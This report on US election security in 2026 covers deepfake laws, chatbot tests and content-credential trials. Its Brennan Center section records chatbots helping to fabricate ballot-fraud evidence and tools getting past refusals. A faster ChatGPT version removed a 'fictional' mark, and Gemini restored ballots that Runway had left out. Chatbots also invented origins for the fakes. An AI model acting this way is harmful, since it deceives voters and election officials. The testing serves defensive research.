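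The Trump administration had cut about 1,000 of CISA's employees and $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of which served state and local election officials. Several secretaries of state, who oversee elections in most states, said the agency's live tabletop exercises and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) were unavailable before the midterms. The handbook recommends these rehearsals. Minnesota expected to pay private companies about $250,000 for penetration tests, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026).

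CISA published a 13-page election security plan on September 24, more than a month late. The plan named no specific threats from Russia, Iran or China. Cisco Aguilar, Nevada's Democratic secretary of state, said "nice effort" about the plan, which came five weeks before the vote. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, was more positive. CISA had kept checking his state's public websites for free, and he had hired one of the agency's departing election advisers. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* that Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day.

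More money might not fix this quickly. Lawrence Norden, who leads the Brennan Center's elections work, told Tech Policy Press in the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that many officials would now refuse federal help. They no longer trust the government, partly because the administration spreads false claims about elections, and the people they used to work with have left. Federal support for sharing information about threats has also ended. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weaker cooperation with states and industry just as AI was making foreign propaganda cheaper.

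States replaced some of what they had lost to federal cuts. At a meeting of state legislatures in the summer of 2026, election administrators broadly agreed that their states were ready. But 75% of local officials in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey said their state or local government had provided nothing extra to make up for the cuts. Both can be true if state governments bought services for themselves while county officials, for whom the handbook was written, went without.

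The advice to form local working groups has held up better. Gorman and Levine had warned that the federal government couldn't give every jurisdiction tailored help, and Norden says election officials now work far more with police, emergency managers and state computer specialists. He attributes this to the threats that around 30% of officials have received. The handbook may not have contributed, since other groups, including the Brennan Center, were giving similar advice.

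### Laws against political deepfakes

State lawmakers have gone well beyond the handbook. Texas and California passed the first state laws on political deepfakes in 2019, and by the end of 2025 more than half of US states had one. Some of these laws require a label, while others ban deceptive fakes for a period before an election. Fortune (2025) noted in December that Congress had yet to enact comprehensive federal standards on deepfakes.

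The main obstacle in the US is the First Amendment, which protects satire and much false political speech. California tested that protection in 2024 with a law against materially deceptive fakes of candidates, election officials and voting equipment. The law applied for 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days afterwards, so it covered much of the fabricated fraud evidence that Gorman and Levine feared. It allowed satirical fakes only if they carried a prominent label.

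Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025, because it restricted too much protected speech when narrower remedies were available. That month he also struck down a companion law requiring large platforms to remove or label such fakes, ruling that it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

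In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban because Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the law and a legislator who sued with him had waited too long. The judge didn't decide whether the ban violates free speech.

A law limited to lies about how to vote would have a better chance in court. In 2018 the Supreme Court suggested that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a law could cover the fake Biden call, but not a fake video of a senator expressing invented opinions.

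Other democracies have gone further. Since January 2024, South Korea has banned realistic deepfakes in campaigning in the 90 days before an election, with prison terms of up to seven years. Brazil's electoral court banned campaign deepfakes in 2024 and required labels on other AI-made material. That year Singapore also passed a ban on realistic manipulated depictions of candidates during an election.

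Badgi (2026) observes in *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up* that even with a valid law, governments struggle to separate political expression from deception and to act before voters see a fake. The false abuse video about James Talarico spread widely within a day, and few courts work that fast. Laws are more likely to deter campaigns, which can be identified and fined, than anonymous accounts run from abroad.

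### Company safeguards and the Brennan Center's tests

Technology companies promised at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 to limit deceptive AI content in elections. By August 2026, Norden could no longer find the website that hosted the agreement, or any recent reporting on whether the companies were keeping it. Some still act against misuse of their own products. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets.

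The Brennan Center tested the products between February and August 2026. Its researchers first posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, borrowing from the biographies and posts of real election deniers. They put false claims about rigged machines and mass fraud to six chatbots and kept pressing when the chatbots disagreed. All six rejected every theory, but half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker wouldn't rig an election, but wrongly added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present.

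The result surprised Norden, who had expected the chatbots to give in to flattery and pressure. But the result applies to old claims that fact-checkers have answered many times. The lie about Talarico was new, and several AI tools repeated it. Norden replies that new fraud stories usually reuse old themes. That is true of stories about ballot stuffing, but it doesn't help with an invented accusation against one candidate.

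In the second part, the researchers tried to make fake evidence of fraud. All the chatbots advised them on making it convincing. Most refused to write 100 prompts for image generators, but Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote them. Every tool the researchers then tried produced some convincing fakes, including a person stuffing a drop box with ballots, a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Some tools added government seals or real officials without being asked.

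The safeguards were also easy to get around, as Ahmed (2026) describes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. One version of ChatGPT would make a Homeland Security memo only if it was marked as fictional, but a faster version then removed the mark. A tool from Runway, a video and image company, drew a man tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters, and Google's Gemini then put the ballots back.

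Finally, the researchers showed the fakes to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most answered incorrectly, even about images they had made, and some invented a real event or a photographer for the picture. A California law in force since August 2 requires AI companies to put digital labels in such images, but most chatbots don't check for them, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026). Norden said only Gemini checked for the labels, and that it improved as a result.

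The Brennan Center repeated the image tests on six generators in October, as Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*. It found real safety improvements only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered the fraud prompts with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

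These tests support Gorman and Levine's prediction that anyone would be able to fabricate evidence of election fraud. They don't show how often people do so, or whether an election board or a judge would believe the result. The researchers also worked hard to get past the safeguards, as a determined forger would, while a casual user might stop at the first refusal. OpenAI's change shows that a company can close some of these gaps within months. That change does less to stop a forger who can switch to another company's tool, as the researchers did when they took Runway's picture to Gemini.

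## Signing real photographs: the trial in the 2024 elections

To prevent fakes, companies would have to block them in every image generator, and detection software has to keep up with each new generator. Gorman also supports marking authentic material. If a newspaper or an election office digitally signs its photographs, people can check whether a picture really came from it, however good fakes become.

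In the handbook, Gorman and Levine recommend that some election offices try this, starting with well-funded offices that have technical skill. They suggest that an office could film the tests that staff run on voting machines before an election. If somebody later spread a doctored version, the office could point to the signed original. Gorman and Levine find the technology promising but "not a silver bullet", and say it may need more testing before offices use it in elections.

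Gorman was more ambitious when GMF announced its own trial that May. She said in the announcement that the remaining challenge was adoption and that these tools "must become as common as driver's licenses" (German Marshall Fund, 2024). A licence is useful because nearly every driver has one and the people who ask to see it know what it means, but signed photographs were neither that common nor that widely understood.

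In January 2025 Gorman presented the work as part of AI safety. The German Marshall Fund quoted her as saying that AI safety includes building guardrails on the most advanced models as well as "fortifying the environments they're used in."

### How a photograph gets its credentials

GMF's trial used the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology companies, media organisations and others founded in 2021. The standard attaches Content Credentials to a file, which are a signed record of its provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was changed. *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA* (Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in detail.

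Suppose a photographer photographs workers counting ballots with a camera that supports the standard. The camera records facts such as the time, the place and the fact that a camera took the picture. It also computes a hash, a number that acts as a fingerprint of the image. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-digit binary number. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash.

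The camera then signs this information with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that private key. A certificate links the public key to a named person, company or product, whose identity the issuing organisation has checked. The recorded facts, the hashes and the signature together form a manifest, which usually travels inside the image file.

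Most cameras can't add a signed manifest when they take a picture, so a newsroom can instead add one when it imports the picture. The signed record then starts at import, so readers have to trust the newsroom about anything that happened to the picture before that.

Next, an editor crops the picture. If the editing program supports the standard, it adds a new manifest that lists the crop, contains a hash of the new version and refers to the first manifest. The program signs the new manifest too, so the file now contains a history of two steps.

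Finally, a reader opens the picture in a checking tool, such as the C2PA's own website. The tool computes the file's hash and compares it with the signed one. The picture passes only if the two match. The tool also checks the signature and whether it recognises the organisation behind the certificate.

If someone has changed a single pixel without recording it, the two hashes differ and the check fails. The failed check doesn't show what changed or why. A website that shrinks a picture to save space can cause the same failure as a forger. A forger can more easily delete the manifest, and the reader then sees an ordinary photograph with no credentials and no warning.

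A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the scene was real or that the caption is true. A staged photograph would still pass every check, and so would an authentic picture of workers moving ballots into storage that someone posted with a caption calling it theft.

A camera can also sign a photograph of a screen that is displaying a fake. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to prevent this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional. After Nikon added signing to its Z6 III in August 2025, a photographer found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture the camera hadn't taken. Nikon revoked all the certificates and suspended the service, which it had not restored by early 2026, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*.

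### What GMF and its partners did

GMF held a training workshop in Mexico City on May 2, 2024, a month before Mexico's general election. Fifteen organisations took part, including newsrooms, fact-checkers, universities and technology companies. They saw live demonstrations of the tools.

Two of GMF's partners then used the tools in their election coverage. CBC News, part of Canada's public broadcaster, ran what GMF called a "limited test", using software from the company Truepic to verify and sign election pictures that other people had taken. Obturador, a Mexican photojournalism agency, trained its photographers to use Microsoft's Content Integrity tools. It planned to cover the vote, the election observers and the presidential transition, and to send the pictures to local media and its own network. That network had just over 28,000 weekly viewers, in a country with nearly 100 million registered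 voters.

CBC later signed pictures of Canadian, Indian and US elections. The Canadian elections were presumably provincial, since Canada had no federal general election in 2024. GMF opened a public archive of the signed pictures on January 9, 2025, according to Truepic's *German Marshall Fund Launches Elections Content Credentials Repository* (2025). GMF's archive page, *The 2024 Elections Content Credentials Repository*, compares credentials to a nutrition label and lists separate reports on the work in Mexico, CBC's signing from April to October 2024, and the later elections.

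The trial showed that newsrooms could sign election pictures. Gorman had also said that the tools would help media organisations build trust with viewers, but GMF's announcements don't describe any test of that. They don't report how many people opened the credentials, or whether doing so made anyone trust the picture more.

GMF's description of the trial as the first use of these technologies "in a global elections context" is hard to defend. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, had already used C2PA manifests in its coverage of the city's legislative election in December 2021 and the selection of its chief executive in May 2022. *Authenticating Election Coverage in Hong Kong*, from Starling Lab, a research group based at Stanford and the University of Southern California, describes how the newspaper published the pictures with an icon that readers could use to see their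 history. Reuters and Starling Lab had tried out prototypes even earlier, during California's presidential primary in March 2020 and then during the transition from Trump to Biden, according to Starling Lab's *Image authentication*.

Another German Marshall Fund page, *AI, Democracy, and the Public Interest*, claims the first use in "major media coverage of an election", which the Hong Kong project also contradicts. GMF could more safely claim to have supported signing in elections in several countries in one year. But it first claimed to be first in May 2024, when the trial was about Mexico.

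Companies that make the tools were closely involved. In the handbook, Gorman and Levine thank Mounir Ibrahim and Maggie Munts of Truepic, both of whom GMF later quoted in support of the trial. They also thank Andy Parsons, who led Adobe's work on content authenticity, and suggest Adobe Photoshop and Microsoft Designer as places to start. Nothing suggests that these companies dictated the advice, and it would be hard to run such a trial without them. But everyone GMF quoted about the trial had organised it, taken part in it or supplied the tools.

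### Signing other people's pictures

The Carter Center, a US organisation that observes elections, tested credentials during its 2024 observation mission in Venezuela. In the Electoral Integrity Project's *Content Credentialed Media in Election Observation Missions*, Ingo Boltz, who supported the mission, explains that the Center wanted to sign pictures as observers took them because somebody could alter a picture before a later signature. A later signature is therefore weak evidence about the original scene, and CBC's part of the trial had this weakness. Boltz adds that a signature from the Carter Center won't convince people who distrust the organisation, and that people who trust it don't need one.

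The second half of this argument goes too far, because people who trust an organisation still need to know that a picture really came from it. A forger can put a CBC logo on an AI-generated picture but can't copy CBC's signature. A signature added later can therefore help expose an impostor, even though it can't prove what happened at a polling station.

Governments have begun to use content credentials. In January 2025, Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, announced a pilot with Microsoft and Truepic, starting with photographs of the legislature's opening day. In Truepic's *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025), he compares the credentials to a blue checkmark. The pilot is close to what the handbook had recommended, although the first pictures weren't of an election. In October 2026, the UK government started a several-week trial of credentials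 on some of its own digital content, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*.

### Do credentials change what people believe?

The most direct evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Kevin Feng and colleagues, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They showed 595 people in the US and UK social media posts with and without information about where the pictures came from. This information often made people doubt deceptive pictures, particularly when it showed that a picture combined several images.

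But when the information was incomplete or invalid, it led some people to disbelieve honest pictures. Participants also confused the reliability of the record with the truth of the picture. Parsons co-wrote the paper, so these findings don't come from people hostile to the technology.

BBC research was more encouraging, since most participants said that seeing credentials made them trust the material more. But researchers had shown them the credentials, whereas in ordinary use they would first have to notice an icon or link, click on it, and understand the result. Starling Lab notes that an earlier New York Times project found the meaning of such data was far from obvious to people.

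The harm to genuine photographs is a particular problem for Gorman's licence comparison. Police suspect drivers who can't show a licence. If signed photographs became as common as licences, people might start to suspect unsigned ones, including those taken by a voter with an old phone. Digital Camera UK (2024) has suggested that, in an ideal world, people might one day doubt any picture without this kind of certification. A politician could then dismiss a genuine photograph because it was unsigned, which would be a new form of the liar's dividend.

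Starling Lab answers that a missing signature doesn't make a picture less authentic, and that readers should still compare several sources. That is correct, but platforms would have to say so when they explain credentials, because Feng's results suggest that many people won't work it out for themselves.

### Getting the credentials to the viewer

Credentials can help only if they are still attached to a picture when a reader sees it, and in 2024 they usually weren't. Boltz reports that Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube removed them from uploaded files. LinkedIn and TikTok kept them and displayed some of the information. Sending a picture through WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal removed them permanently, as did saving it to the ordinary photo library on an iPhone.

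Even readers who looked for the credentials could get a confusing result. The Carter Center used two phone apps, one commercial and one free. Adobe's and Microsoft's checking sites didn't recognise the free app's certificate, so they displayed a warning that its credentials had an "unknown" origin. A voter could easily have taken this as a sign that the picture was fake.

CBC ran into similar problems inside its own systems. By September 2025 it had built its own signing tool and published its first signed pictures on its website, each with a link to a checking page. But Armstrong (2025), in *Building Trust in the AI Era*, reports that credentials often disappeared or failed the check after pictures passed through CBC's library or were published online. The services that deliver web pages often stripped them while resizing pictures. In one test, a checking tool labelled edits made with Adobe's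 AI software only as "Other edits", which didn't tell readers that AI had been used.

CBC hopes to build signing into new systems that will replace its current library and publishing software. It is also considering watermarks hidden in the picture and fingerprints stored in a database. Either could let a checking tool find the credentials again after a platform has removed them, but only if someone runs the tool.

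Platforms have improved since 2024, though unevenly. The best measurements are of labels for AI-generated material, which often rely on the same credentials. In late 2025 the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them correctly. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

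Some of these failures came from incompatible methods. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard and that Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Meta marked its images with another kind of data, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't read. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its platform Instagram apparently didn't read C2PA data.

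TikTok joined the committee in July 2026. In its announcement, C2PA (2026) said that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using credentials, watermarks and labels added by users. Labelling can therefore work on a huge scale, but the figure doesn't measure what share of AI material TikTok catches.

### Provenance rules in 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes, and a voluntary code sets out how companies can comply (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Generative AI systems on the market before that date had until December 2 to start marking their output in a form that software can read. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), companies that don't comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever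 is higher.

The US has no equivalent federal rule. Gorman and Levine pointed to President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which called for standards that would let people check that government communications were authentic. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California has gone further. Besides its law on labelling AI images, it passed a second law in 2025 that covers large platforms, where credentials usually get lost. From January 2027, the law is due to require these platforms to show users a file's provenance data and to stop knowingly removing it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state will have to give users the option of embedding such data.

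The EU rules support GMF's approach less, because they require marks on artificial material, while GMF wanted marks on real material. California's second law would directly help a news agency like Obturador, because the agency's credentials would be more likely to reach people on social media.

### Phones and the risk to photographers

Most pictures of an election come from people who don't own a special camera. The Carter Center gave its observers work phones with signing apps installed, but the observers often went back to the normal camera because the apps took too long to start. The Hong Kong photographers first used an even clumsier system that made them enter a PIN after every picture. Many people will sign their pictures only if signing is part of the phone's ordinary camera.

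Google's Pixel phones now sign photographs using the C2PA standard, and in September 2026 Apple announced its own system for the iPhone 18 Pro. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the iPhone's camera sensor signs the raw image before any other part of the phone can alter it. Users have to choose this mode before they take the picture, so most photographs will probably remain unsigned. Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the system's fraud checks cover photographs of a screen.

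Wider use creates a danger for photographers. Boltz warns that credentials can identify a phone and its owner, which could give an authoritarian government a list of people who had documented its abuses. The human rights group WITNESS, where Gregory has worked on these problems for over a decade, has long warned against making authentication mandatory.

Apple's design addresses much of this concern. The system doesn't need the location, and every finished picture carries the same Apple signature, so the signature doesn't identify the photographer. But the authenticated version keeps whatever the user removed from the ordinary photograph. Someone who blurs a witness's face and then shares the authenticated version as proof would reveal the face.

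### Fake audio and private messages

Signing photographs would have done little about the fakes that worried Gorman most. The Slovak and New Hampshire recordings were audio only, and WhatsApp carried many of the fakes GMF counted. The C2PA standard covers audio files such as MP3s, but WhatsApp removed the credentials in the Carter Center's test, and a listener can't inspect credentials on an ordinary phone call.

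The main difficulty, which better software wouldn't remove, is that a political party could sign all its real recordings and still not prove that an unsigned one was false. A news agency can answer an altered photograph by publishing the signed original, but Michal Šimečka had no original to publish, because the conversation in the Slovak recording never took place.

Signing could be more useful when a politician dismisses a real recording as fake. It would work best for recordings whose makers are happy to be identified, such as an election office's film of a ballot count. Someone who secretly records a politician has good reason not to sign the recording.
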